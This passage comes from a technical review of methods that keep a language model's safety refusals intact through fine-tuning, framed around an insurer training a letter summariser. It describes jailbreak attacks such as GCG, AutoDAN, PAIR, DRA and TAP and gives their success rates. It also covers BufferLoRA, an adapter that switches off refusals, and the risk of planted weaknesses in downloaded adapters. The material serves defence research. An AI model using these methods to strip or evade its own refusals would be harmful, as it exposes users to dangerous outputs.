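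SafeGrad had by far the lowest ASR in every row, but it is hard to say how much of this comes from projection because SafeGrad also put more weight on safety. It gave safety a weight of at least 1, compared with about 0.1 in plain mixing, and drew a batch of safety examples at every step. When 20% of the data was harmful, ASR was 32.7% for plain mixing, 11.7% for a version of SafeGrad with the ordinary safety error, and 4.4% for the full method. The difference between the two SafeGrad versions shows how much the KL term adds. Isolating the effect of projection would require a run with the same KL term and ρ but no projection.

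Training with SafeGrad uses more computing resources, mainly because the original model also has to process the safety examples. On one task, its memory use multiplied by training time was nearly four times that of ordinary fine-tuning. The KL term also preserves the original model's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the insurer's model already summarises burglary manuals, SafeGrad will help preserve that behaviour. To preserve an added defence, the insurer would need to include the defensive adapter in the reference model.

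### Projection without a safety term

Zhang and colleagues' January 2026 method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), has no λ because it never trains on the safety error. It uses safety data only to decide which parts of the task gradient to discard:

1. It computes the task gradient from a batch of 64 examples and the safety gradient from a single example, a question about bypassing safety checks followed by a short refusal.
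2. If their dot product is zero or positive, it applies the task gradient unchanged.
3. If it is negative, it arranges the safety gradient as matrices and finds the main output directions of each, about ten in all, which form the columns of a matrix U.
4. It removes everything the task gradient would do along those directions, G − UUᵀG, and applies the rest.

This removes more than the worked example does, because it also discards changes along those directions that would not have harmed safety. Little is lost as long as U has few columns, since ten directions out of 4,096 are about 0.2%. With 100 or 1,000 directions, accuracy on mathematics fell noticeably.

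On code, as on mathematics, SPF protected the models with little loss in task score. After five epochs of ordinary training, Llama had an ASR of 28.5% and a task score of 98.3%. With SPF, its ASR was 0.0% and its task score was 98.0%. Mistral's ASR was 34.5% with ordinary training and 4.2% with SPF, and its task score was half a point lower with SPF.

Zhang and colleagues also compared several joint methods by training Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs on one dataset of mathematics problems with harmful examples mixed in. DeepAlign is the method that extends refusal training deeper into the answer.

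| Method | Safety examples | ASR (%) | Mathematics (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 97.4 | 84.9 | 69.2 |
| Plain mixing | 1,000 | 29.4 | 82.7 | 65.1 |
| BackdoorAlign | 500 | 19.5 | 81.0 | 60.2 |
| Lisa | 500 | 12.6 | 83.2 | 66.3 |
| DeepAlign | 256 | 1.5 | 83.6 | 68.8 |
| SPF | 1 | 0.0 | 84.7 | 69.0 |

Task accuracy differs by only four points at most. BackdoorAlign lost nine points on MMLU here, but Wang and colleagues found no such loss, so a method's effect on accuracy can depend heavily on who runs it and how.

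### Jailbreaks after harmless training

Almost all the figures so far come from plain harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues also attacked their models with jailbreaks after five epochs of harmless code training. They used GCG, the automated string search; AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreak prompts; PAIR, which has another model rewrite the request; DRA, which disguises a request and has the target reconstruct it; and AutoDAN-Turbo, an agent that collects strategies as it runs. Each table cell gives the ASR for the original model, ordinary training and SPF.

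| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 21.6 / 58.8 / 5.2 | 69.8 / 92.2 / 10.4 | 59.2 / 85.3 / 7.5 |
| AutoDAN | 2.0 / 61.5 / 0.5 | 72.5 / 95.7 / 13.2 | 47.3 / 68.1 / 5.7 |
| PAIR | 16.6 / 45.1 / 2.4 | 61.1 / 80.6 / 10.8 | 50.2 / 72.3 / 6.4 |
| DRA | 73.5 / 100 / 17.6 | 92.5 / 100 / 16.4 | 83.0 / 100 / 10.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 36.6 / 100 / 12.9 | 96.9 / 100 / 33.6 | 82.7 / 100 / 25.8 |

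The AutoDAN attack almost never worked on Llama before ordinary training to write database queries, but afterwards it worked on 61.5% of requests. A test with plain requests would have shown a rise to only 28.5%.

The results for SPF are good enough to raise doubts. It adds no refusal training beyond the one example it uses to find directions, yet it left all three models far more resistant to every attack than they were before training. Task examples that happen to push towards safety could explain this, as with Mistral's gain on mathematics, but it seems surprising that database queries would teach Mistral to resist DRA. The models may again have become more likely to refuse requests in general, which neither the task scores nor MMLU would necessarily reveal. The tests also used existing attacks, none of which were designed to defeat SPF.

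SPF depends on harmless tasks conflicting with safety, and the two groups disagree about whether they do. Yi and colleagues report a cosine of 0.02 between the task and safety gradients on harmless data, falling to −0.16 when all the data is harmful, and conclude that harmless data causes no conflict. Zhang and colleagues found mostly negative cosines on mathematics and code. The studies used different models and safety examples, and a single cosine near zero doesn't rule out conflict at some training steps. If Yi and colleagues are right about tasks like the insurer's, projection would rarely change the updates on clean letters, and most of the protection would have to come from an added safety term.

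### Tightening on risky batches

Goel and colleagues, in February 2026, let the weight depend on the training data. Their adaptive regularisation minimises

L = (1 − β)L_task + βL_KL

where L_KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a safe reference model. For each batch of training examples, a critic produces a risk score s between 0 and 1, and the weight is

β = 0.1 + 0.8s

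β is 0.1 for batches that look harmless, which lets the model learn almost freely, and 0.9 for batches that look dangerous, which keeps it close to the reference model. Dividing by 1 − β converts this to the notation of the joint objective, where λ ranges from about 0.11 to 9. The critic can be a simple classifier that uses the model's activations before it answers, which adds almost no training time, or a separate language model that grades the answers, which adds about 18% to training time. Both versions need about twice the memory of ordinary fine-tuning.

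When 1% of the Alpaca training data was harmful, Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 89.3% after ordinary training and 3.2% with adaptive regularisation. Its win rate on ordinary instructions, as judged by another model, was 0.80 and 0.79 respectively. Constrained fine-tuning, which holds the first few tokens of each answer close to the original model, gave an ASR of 7.2% and a win rate of 0.77. All these tests used plain requests.

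The harmless test, on mathematics, is harder to interpret because four of the five models were worse at mathematics after training on it. Llama's score fell from 79.4% to 73.6% with ordinary training and to 77.2% with adaptive regularisation. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 89.2% to 74.1% and 78.5% respectively. Llama's ASR was 12.3% after ordinary training, 3.7% with constrained fine-tuning and 2.7% with adaptive regularisation. Qwen's was 14.3%, 12.7% and 11.7%, a much smaller gain. When training does more harm than good, a penalty for moving away from the original model will naturally look good on both measures, and not training the model at all would have looked better still. SafeGrad's higher score on mathematics may have a similar cause.

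It is also unclear how much the adaptation contributes. On 300 purely harmful examples, the adaptive method left Qwen2.5-3B with an ASR of 9.1% and Llama-3.2-3B with 6.7%. A fixed β of 0.9 gave 9.3% and 6.7%. Similar results are expected here, because the critic should rate every batch as dangerous and keep β near 0.9. Adapting β should help on mixed or harmless data, where a fixed β of 0.9 would slow learning, but the fixed-β runs used only harmful data.

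Most of the insurer's letters would have a low s, so the protection would come from a light, nearly constant penalty. A letter about an assault might get a high score, and the model would then learn less from the kind of letter it most needs to tell apart from harmful requests.

### Weight, ratio and training length

Raising λ should make the model safer and eventually worse at the task, but the range of λ over which this trade-off matters depends on the method. When Yi and colleagues increased SafeGrad's ρ from 0.5 to 100, the ASR fell from 4.4% to 3.4% and sentiment accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. The lowest weight already gave almost all of the protection, and above a weight of 10 the safety gains were marginal while accuracy kept falling.

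With a plain weighted sum, the weight λ is harder to choose. Zhang and colleagues varied the balance between the two errors on four tasks. A fairly wide range of settings worked for code, but only a narrow one worked for mathematics, and for some tasks the good ranges barely overlapped. (Their formula and description differ on which error the weight multiplies, but this doesn't affect the pattern.) The insurer therefore can't copy a value of λ from a study of database queries. It would have to try several on its own letters and measure safety and summary quality for each.

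Longer training moves the model further towards the task and, with most methods, away from safety. DeepAlign left Llama with an ASR of 10.8% after five epochs of code and 25.0% after twenty. Under simplifying assumptions, including a projection that works perfectly at every step, Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the total rise in the safety error:

rise in L_safe ≤ Cₛη × (fall in L_task) + ½CₛCₜη³σ²T

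Cₛ and Cₜ are upper bounds on the curvature of the two errors, σ² is the noise in the task gradient and T is the number of steps. For the same improvement in the summaries, halving the learning rate η halves the first term. The second term falls to a quarter, even if training takes twice as many steps. A lower learning rate is therefore safer in theory, provided training stops once the task is learned.

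Two studies trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same mathematics problems, with opposite results. Zhang and colleagues ran five epochs in batches of 64 at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, about 580 steps, and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 84.9%. Goel and colleagues list twenty epochs in batches of 8 at 10⁻⁴, or about 18,700 steps, and accuracy fell. The two studies also used different methods to update the weights, so the number of steps isn't the only possible cause. Still, if the summaries stop improving, further training adds risk without benefit.

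### Too many refusals

A high λ or a large share of refusals can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Training it to refuse one harmful prompt makes it somewhat more likely to refuse other prompts with similar words, and only harmless examples with similar words counteract this. In an extreme case, Fu and colleagues' Llama-1 stopped processing most ordinary news articles after such training.

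The tests used in studies of joint training would mostly not detect a model that refuses legitimate tasks because they mention crime or harm. SafeGrad's utility score is accuracy on sentiment, news topics or mathematics, and the other studies use database queries, dialogues, exam questions and general instructions. A model could score well on all of these and still refuse to summarise a claim about an arson attack.

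Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 letters a month, ten of which contain a harmful request. With one value of λ, the model answers 10% of the harmful requests and refuses 0.5% of the harmless letters. With a higher value, the rates are 5% and 2%. The higher value prevents one harmful answer every two months but adds about 150 wrongly refused letters every month. This might be worthwhile if a single harmful answer could do great damage. A table of ASR and summary scores would show the drop in harmful answers but not the added refusals.

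The insurer's own data offers some protection against over-refusal, because letters about burglaries and assaults, paired with normal summaries, teach the model not to refuse over such words alone. If these letters are rare, the insurer could include more of them when it adds safety examples, and hold some out of training to measure over-refusal at each value of λ.

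## Can the defence be protected while the task is learned?

The insurer could freeze its defensive adapter and train a separate adapter on the letters. This would leave the defence's weights unchanged, but the model might still stop refusing, because its answers depend on both adapters.

Suppose the model refuses a request when an internal score is above 2. A harmful request scores 1 without any adapter, and the defensive adapter adds 3, so the model refuses. After training on letters, the task adapter subtracts 2.5 from the score of the same request. The total is now 1.5 and the model complies, even though the defensive adapter still adds 3. In a model with many layers it may add less, because task adapters in earlier layers change the activations the defensive adapter receives.

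Ordinary LoRA training already tests whether freezing weights protects the defence, because it freezes all of a chat model's original weights, including any that make it refuse. Li, Si and colleagues (*SaLoRA*, 2025) found that one epoch of LoRA training on Alpaca still raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to as much as 31.7%.

Before the fine-tuning, they also trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell harmful prompts with safe answers from harmless material. When they applied the same classifiers to the fine-tuned model, accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer. The model may still have encoded the distinction in its shifted activations, where new classifiers might have found it. But a frozen defensive adapter, like the old classifiers, learned from activations that the model no longer produces.

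Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested a more selective kind of freezing while developing GuardSpace, which splits the weights by their effect on harmful prompts. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics with 10% unsafe examples mixed in. Ordinary LoRA gave an ASR of 56.0%. Freezing the parts of the weights that mattered most for harmful prompts, and training only the parts that mattered least, lowered the ASR only to 52.0%. Adding a limit on which inputs the trained part could act on lowered it to 3.6%.

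### Blocking some of the adapter's outputs

SaLoRA limits what the task adapter can write. For each layer that it adapts, the method works as follows:

1. It runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model and records the layer's outputs.
2. It finds the 32 directions that account for most of those outputs and makes them the columns of a matrix U.
3. It builds a fixed matrix C = I − UUᵀ, which removes anything that lies along those directions.
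4. It trains the task adapter BA with C placed after it, so the layer adds CBA instead of BA.

Whatever the adapter learns, it can't change the layer's output along the 32 blocked directions. To protect an added defence as well as the model's original refusals, the insurer could merge the defensive adapter into the weights before the first step.

In a layer with 4,096 outputs, 32 directions are only 0.8% of the total, but the task may need them. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations with largely the same main directions. Li and colleagues found that SaLoRA scored lower on commonsense reasoning than ordinary LoRA when they started the adapter in the usual way, with B at zero.

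SaLoRA makes up for this by using the task data to choose the adapter's starting weights. It runs training examples through the model, finds the layer's strongest output directions on them, and builds the initial adapter from the main components of W that lie in those directions. It then subtracts this adapter from the frozen weights, so the model behaves as before until training begins. With this change, SaLoRA averaged 62.3% on eight commonsense tests at rank 32, with an attack success rate of 1.4%, compared with 60.5% and 5.8% for ordinary LoRA.

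The table shows the ASR before and after training on Alpaca with rank-32 adapters.

| Model | Before (%) | LoRA (%) | SaLoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 71.7 | 36.5 |

Li and colleagues took the prompts for building C and for this test from the same collection, AdvBench, so the results show how well SaLoRA protects against familiar kinds of request. They also tried jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, using suffixes that GCG had found on two other models. SaLoRA resisted them about as well as the original model did. An attacker who searched for suffixes using the SaLoRA model itself might have more success.

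SaLoRA makes it harder for the task adapter to cancel a refusal, but doesn't rule it out. The adapter can still change how a layer responds to a harmful request along the other 4,064 directions, all of which feed into the next layer.

### Blocking some of the adapter's inputs

GuardSpace puts the restriction on the other side of the adapter. The layer computes

W′ + BAP

where P is a fixed matrix that removes certain input directions before the adapter sees them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues record the activations X that a set of harmful prompts produces at each layer. They then build P from the null space of those activations, which is the set of directions in which X has no component. For every recorded activation x, Px = 0, so the adapter adds nothing.

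If this holds at every layer, it solves both problems with freezing. The first layer gives the same output for a recorded prompt as it did before task training, so the second layer receives the same input and also gives the same output, and so on through the last layer. The model's probabilities for the first word of its answer are therefore unchanged. This guarantee doesn't cover later words, because the model then also processes the words it has generated, and the recording contains only prompts.

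An example with two input dimensions shows the restriction's drawbacks. Suppose all the recorded harmful activations lie along (1, 0), so that P sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. An ordinary letter produces (1, 4). The adapter receives (0, 4) and can learn from most of the activation. A letter about a stabbing produces (4, 1), but the adapter receives only (0, 1), so the model may keep summarising such letters in its old style. A harmful request written in cipher produces (0, 3), which P leaves unchanged, so the adapter acts on it as if there were no protection.

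With real data, the null space may be almost empty. Zhang, Yang and colleagues normally build P from 520 short prompts. At 12 tokens each, these would give 6,240 activations, more than enough to span a 4,096-dimensional space. The method presumably has to treat very weak directions as part of the null space, and the cut-off determines both how much the adapter can learn and how much it can disturb a refusal.

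The restriction seems to have done very little to hinder learning mathematics. Task accuracy was stable regardless of the number of prompts, while the ASR was 24.8% with 120 prompts and stayed between 4% and 6% with more than about 220. But mathematics problems look nothing like harmful prompts. The insurer's letters describe burglaries, assaults and fires, so they probably share more directions with the recording.

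The insurer would also have trouble protecting the model's refusals when harmful instructions are pasted into letters. It would add such letters to the recording, but most of their words, such as greetings, dates and policy numbers, also appear in ordinary letters, so P would hide those words from the adapter too. Covering harmful versions of the task more fully may therefore leave the model less able to learn the task itself. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared only recordings from general collections, so their results don't show how serious this problem is.

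Initialising the adapter from the 128 components of each weight matrix that matter least for harmful prompts adds much less protection than P does. Keeping P but using an ordinary initialisation raised the ASR only from 3.6% to 5.2% and lowered accuracy from 28.0% to 26.2%.

SC-LoRA, a related method from 2025, constrains only the adapter's starting subspace. The adapter starts in directions that matter a lot for the task and little for the behaviour it should preserve, but training can then move it away from them. GuardSpace's ASR was 52.0% without the projector, which suggests that choosing the starting directions carefully may not be enough to protect the defence, although SC-LoRA chooses them differently.

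GuardSpace has a much smaller advantage on clean data. After training on mathematics with no unsafe examples, Llama-2's ASR was 8.8% with LoRA, 2.8% with GuardSpace and 2.4% with AsFT, the same as before training. Accuracy was 26.0% with GuardSpace, 24.6% with LoRA and 23.2% with AsFT. With 20% unsafe examples, the ASR was 60.0% with LoRA, 20.8% with AsFT and 2.4% with GuardSpace. These tests used plain requests.

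### Does harmless data push against safety?

Instead of restricting the task adapter, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, try to remove the pressure that makes it unlearn refusals. To measure that pressure, they define a Safety Gradient Score for each layer:

S = (1/N) Σ gᵢ · v / ‖v‖

Here gᵢ is the gradient from training example i, N is the number of examples, and v is a safety direction, which they take from the weights of a LoRA trained to make the model safer. They read a negative score as a push away from safety. (A training step moves against the gradient, so this reading works only if g stands for the direction of the update.)

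They computed the score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful examples and 1,000 mathematics problems. Both sets gave negative scores in the first half of the network, so even harmless mathematics seemed to push the model away from safety. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had found a similar result by comparing task and safety gradients. Yi and colleagues, however, had found almost no conflict on harmless data.

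The evidence is limited because Ham and colleagues report the layers where the contrast was clearest and don't compare v with a random direction or an unrelated adapter's weights. Since researchers dispute whether any direction is specific to safety, a negative score might only mean that mathematics training moves the model away from its earlier training in general.

They then repeated the measurement on a copy of the model that no longer refused harmful requests. Its scores were close to zero on both kinds of data. On harmful data, this is because the copy already predicts harmful answers well and has little left to learn from them. On mathematics, however, its gradients in the later layers were about as large as the original model's and pointed in similar directions, so it could apparently still learn the task.

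### Removing refusals during training and restoring them afterwards

Ham and colleagues use this result in a method called Buffer-and-Reinforce, which they designed for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. It involves three LoRA adapters:

- BufferLoRA temporarily switches off the model's refusals. The company attaches it while the model learns the task, keeps it frozen, and removes it afterwards.
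- UserLoRA learns the task. It is the only adapter that changes while the model trains on the customer's data.
- ReinforceLoRA is a general defensive adapter. The company trains it in advance, with BufferLoRA attached, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. When Ham and colleagues trained it on refusals alone, it learned to refuse everything.

The company can reuse BufferLoRA and ReinforceLoRA for every customer, and training on the customer's data takes no longer than usual. But BufferLoRA would be dangerous if it leaked, so Ham and colleagues say the company should strictly control access to it. A firm like the insurer, which trains its own model, would have to create and guard such an adapter itself.

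After task training, the company removes BufferLoRA and combines the other two:

W_final = W_base + ½(W_U + W̃_R)

W_U is the weight change from UserLoRA. W̃_R is the change from ReinforceLoRA after a projection that reduces its overlap with the task:

W̃_R = (I − αQQᵀ)W_R

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span every output UserLoRA can produce. The method gets them from UserLoRA's B matrix by QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and the amounts of each. The setting α controls how much of the overlap the method removes.

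Suppose a layer has two outputs and UserLoRA writes along the single direction q = (0.6, 0.8). For some input, UserLoRA adds (3, 4) and ReinforceLoRA adds (2, 1). The overlap is the part of (2, 1) that lies along q. It has length 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so it equals (1.2, 1.6). With α = 1, the projection removes all of it and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to q. Averaging this with (3, 4) gives (1.9, 1.7).

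Ham and colleagues use α = 0.1, which removes only a tenth of the overlap. ReinforceLoRA's contribution is then (1.88, 0.84) before averaging, and the final change is (2.44, 2.42). The method doesn't restrict what UserLoRA learns, but in both cases averaging halves its contribution from (3, 4) to (1.5, 2).

### Results for Buffer-and-Reinforce

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, a mix of mathematics problems and harmful data in varying proportions. Each cell gives the ASR on plain harmful requests, then the mathematics accuracy, both in per cent. Security Vector is an earlier method that also uses a temporary harmful module.

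| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.0 / 70.6 | 75.2 / 69.0 | 80.7 / 67.3 |
| Plain mixing of safety examples | 7.9 / 70.4 | 19.6 / 69.4 | 66.3 / 67.2 |
| Security Vector | 24.3 / 72.3 | 22.1 / 71.3 | 25.3 / 68.7 |
| *AsFT* | 21.1 / 67.0 | 26.7 / 68.4 | 32.2 / 69.3 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7 / 76.0 | 8.1 / 76.6 | 8.2 / 75.2 |

Buffer-and-Reinforce is far safer than the alternatives when the data contains many harmful examples. On harmless data, adding 100 safety examples to the task data made the model as safe as Buffer-and-Reinforce did, but almost six points less accurate. The pattern was similar for other models. With 10% harmful data, Buffer-and-Reinforce had an ASR of 3.0% on Gemma-2-9B and 5.5% on Qwen3-4B, and its accuracy was within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning on both.

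Adding training data had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR) under Buffer-and-Reinforce. As the training set grew from 500 to 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, the ASR stayed between 8.2% and 9.1%, while under ordinary fine-tuning it rose from 61.8% to 80.0%. When all the examples were harmless, in sets of 1,000 to 7,000, the ASR stayed at about 9% with Buffer-and-Reinforce, compared with about 30% with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was about 77% with Buffer-and-Reinforce and about 71% with ordinary fine-tuning.

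Ham and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the results on harmless data, the case closest to the insurer's:

| BufferLoRA | ReinforceLoRA | Projection | ASR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 32.6 | 71.3 |
| Yes | No | No | 17.8 | 75.1 |
| No | Yes | No | 3.8 | 68.9 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4.3 | 74.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 8.5 | 75.5 |
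| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.9 | 76.4 |

BufferLoRA helps on its own, but once ReinforceLoRA and the projection are in place, it adds less than one percentage point of accuracy and no safety on clean data. A firm that trusts its data could therefore leave out BufferLoRA, the most dangerous part of the method. With 10% harmful data, however, leaving it out raised the ASR from 8.4% to 21.8% and cut accuracy from 77.5% to 56.6%.

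The effect of the projection is harder to explain. With 10% harmful data, increasing α from 0 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 74.0% to 77.5% and the ASR from 4.7% to 8.4%. Increasing it further, to 1, changed very little. It would be strange if removing a tenth of the overlap had a large effect and removing the rest had almost none. Ham and colleagues describe the version with α = 0 as adding ReinforceLoRA directly, so that version may also have skipped the averaging. If so, halving the two updates could explain the difference, and the projection might contribute little. A run with averaging but no projection would settle this.

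They also compared their projection merge with three general methods for combining adapters, again with 10% harmful data. Task Arithmetic had an ASR of 12.4% and an accuracy of 70.9%. TIES-Merging had 7.9% and 74.8%, LoRA-LEGO had 6.4% and 74.2%, and the projection merge had 8.4% and 77.5%. The projection merge was the most accurate, but LoRA-LEGO had the lowest ASR, so someone who cared more about safety could reasonably prefer it.

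The protected model resisted the jailbreak methods PAIR and TAP less well than it resisted plain requests. After the model was trained with 10% harmful data, PAIR succeeded 27.0% of the time, about three times as often as plain requests. TAP, which extends PAIR into a branching search over rewritten requests, succeeded 20.0% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, the rates were 68.4% for PAIR and 53.0% for TAP. GCG succeeded against the protected model only 3.1% of the time, less often than plain requests, so either the GCG search was weak or the test used easier prompts.

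Ham and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks, one with latent adversarial training and one with a related method called ReFAT. After ordinary fine-tuning, both had an ASR of 74.0%, compared with 75.2% for the unhardened model, so the earlier hardening made practically no difference. But the default training data included 10% harmful examples, and the test used plain requests, so the result doesn't show how training on harmless letters would affect resistance to jailbreaks. With Buffer-and-Reinforce, the two models had ASRs of 3.1% and 3.5%, although much of that protection may come from the added ReinforceLoRA rather than the original hardening.

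### Hardening the model before task training

Another approach is to train the model in advance so that later changes to its weights do less damage. The insurer could then fine-tune it as usual. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents one such method, PATCHER, which trains all of the model's weights instead of adding an adapter.

PATCHER alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, it simulates harmful fine-tuning on a copy of the model and records the total change in the weights, δ. In the defence stage, it trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that change:

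L = αL_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L_safe(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, and α is normally 0.5. Simulating a new attack for every training step would be very slow, so PATCHER reuses each δ for up to 1,000 steps. The whole procedure takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the two stages run in parallel.

In the main experiment, the researchers hardened Qwen2.5-1.5B and then fine-tuned all of its weights on a mixture of mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Averaged over three sets of plain harmful requests, the attack success rate was 20.9% with PATCHER and 51.1% with ordinary safety training. PATCHER's advantage shrank to about three to six points when four other language models graded the answers.

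The protection also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. The researchers suggest that small datasets change the weights in similar ways, which the simulated attacks cover well, while larger ones cause more varied changes. Training longer on a set of fixed size did not weaken the protection, and PATCHER kept its lead over the other methods as the number of steps rose. The number of letters the insurer uses may therefore matter more than how long it trains on them, but the comparison is uncertain because these tests included harmful examples.

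PATCHER protected the model less well when the harmless part of the data was general instructions or coding tasks than when it was mathematics. The researchers think this is because general instructions are more like the harmful examples. Letters with written summaries are probably closer to general instructions than to mathematics.

PATCHER also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks. PAIR's success rate was 53.5%, compared with 95.5% after ordinary safety training, and GCG's was 15.0%, compared with 53.5%. PATCHER did about as well as latent adversarial training against PAIR, and better against GCG. The description of this test doesn't mention any task training beforehand, so the results don't show that the resistance would last through it.

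The results for LoRA are the least encouraging for the insurer. When the researchers fine-tuned the hardened model with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, its ASR was close to that of a model with ordinary safety training. Its accuracy on mathematics was 16.6% at rank 32 and 20.0% at rank 128, compared with 29.6% with full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a model trained to be unaffected by small changes in its weights may also be harder to teach with a small adapter. Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the low learning rate, which suits full fine-tuning better than LoRA. But when they multiplied the learning rate by five, the hardened model's ASR rose above 60%.

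## Can a general defence be added and adjusted after task training?

Suppose the insurer has already trained its summariser and only then decides that it needs a defence. It could take a defensive adapter trained on general safety data and add its weight change to that of the task adapter:

W = W_base + aΔW_task + bΔW_safe

The numbers a and b set the strength of each adapter. Changing them takes no training, so the insurer can try a dozen settings and test each for summary quality and refusals.

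### Why two good adapters can interfere

Each adapter was trained without the other, so adding both can overshoot. Suppose a model has one trainable weight w, which starts at 0, and that summaries and refusals each have an error of (w − 1)². The task adapter and the defensive adapter each add 1, so either one alone brings both errors to 0. Together they move w to 2, where both errors are as large as they were before training. Setting the scaling factors a and b to 0.5 brings w back to 1.

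Scaling can't resolve a real conflict between adapters. If refusals work best at w = −1 instead, the two adapters cancel out at equal strength, and any other setting helps one goal and harms the other. A language model has billions of weights, so a pair of adapters may overshoot on some weights and conflict on others.

*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) measured interference by adding four public LoRA adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The adapters were for mathematics, code, medicine and general language tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers on mathematical word problems (GSM8K), short programs (HumanEval) and competition mathematics (MATH-500).

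| Adapters | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.154 |
| All four, full strength | 0.603 | 0.445 | 0.142 |
| All four, half strength | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.170 |

Halving the updates restored the GSM8K score but recovered only about 63% of the loss on HumanEval. None of the four adapters improved GSM8K when used alone, so the GSM8K recovery means the merge stopped damaging the original model, not that it combined useful skills. None of them was a defence adapter, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a defence still works at half strength.

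The mathematics adapter changed the weights about ten times as much as any of the others (total size 16.6, versus 1.1 to 1.7), so much of the benefit may have come from weakening that one adapter. If the insurer's task adapter is similarly large, a defensive adapter with b = 1 could still be weak by comparison.

Faulty adapters can make merging look worse than it is. One candidate had been trained for Llama-3 instead of Llama-3.1, and including it increased the loss on GSM8K from 9.2 to 21.7 points. Another changed the weights so little that it had no effect. Aharon and colleagues therefore check that an adapter matches the exact base model and that its weight change isn't close to zero. Only six of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed both checks.

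The insurer should run the same checks on a defence it downloads. A defensive adapter that does nothing leaves the summaries intact, so a firm that tested only the summaries might think the merge had worked. An adapter can also pass both checks and still contain a hidden weakness that an attacker planted.

### SafeGene: a separate strength for each layer

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, replace the single strength b with one number per layer and fit these numbers to the finished task model. They build the defence once for each base model and reuse it for every task:

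1. They take an aligned chat model as the teacher and make a degraded copy by fine-tuning it on 320 harmful examples. They attach a rank-64 LoRA to every layer of the copy and train it to behave like the teacher again. The training error covers the wording of safe answers, the teacher's word probabilities on harmful prompts and, at half weight, answers to harmless prompts. An aligned model would already refuse most harmful prompts, so it would leave the adapter with less to learn.
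2. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the repaired copy and measure the average size of the activations after each layer. They score each layer by μₕ − γμ_b, where μₕ is the average on harmful prompts, μ_b is the average on harmless ones, and γ sets how much the harmless activity counts against the layer. They keep the adapter only in the top 70% of layers.
3. They attach this module to the finished task model and freeze it. In each remaining layer ℓ, the model adds α_ℓΔW_ℓ, and only the coefficient α_ℓ can change.

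Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the last step fits only about 20 numbers. It uses 64 harmful prompts with safe answers and 64 harmless examples from the task, and minimises

L = L_harmful + 0.5L_task + 0.1Σ(α_ℓ − 1)² + 0.01Σ|α_ℓ|

The third term keeps each coefficient near its starting value of 1, and the fourth pulls it towards zero so that an unhelpful layer can be switched off. If the examples had no effect on a layer's coefficient, it would settle at 0.95, where 0.2(α − 1) + 0.01 = 0. The adjustment therefore leaves the module nearly unchanged unless the examples have a strong effect on the coefficients.

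Wang and colleagues describe the 128 examples as safety data from the target domain, but according to their list of settings, the harmful prompts come from the general safety data. For the insurer, this would mean 64 ordinary letters and 64 general harmful questions. Adjusting the defence on these examples can fit it to the changed weights and limit its effect on ordinary letters, but it gives the defence no examples of harmful letters.

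### Results on five models

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on each of four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each task had 9,000 harmless training examples. The table shows averages across the tasks and across three fixed sets of plain harmful prompts.

| Model | ASR before task training (%) | After task training (%) | With SafeGene (%) | Task accuracy, without → with SafeGene (%) |
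|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 42.9 | 32.5 | 90.8 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 51.0 | 29.5 | 87.4 → 87.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6 | 41.9 | 32.6 | 87.8 → 87.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1 | 23.7 | 11.9 | 93.4 → 94.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 40.2 | 35.8 | 91.0 → 90.3 |

Across all five models, task training raised the average ASR from 32.21% to 39.91%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.44%. Average accuracy was 90.06% without SafeGene and 90.12% with it. The slight increase comes from GLM, whose accuracy on news topics rose by almost six points, a surprising gain for a safety module. The other four models lost about 0.3 points on average.

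The benefit varies a lot between models. On Llama, the model closest to the insurer's, SafeGene lowered the ASR by only 4.4 points. On GLM, the module halved the ASR even though task training had barely weakened the model's refusals, so it was adding new safety training rather than repairing damage.

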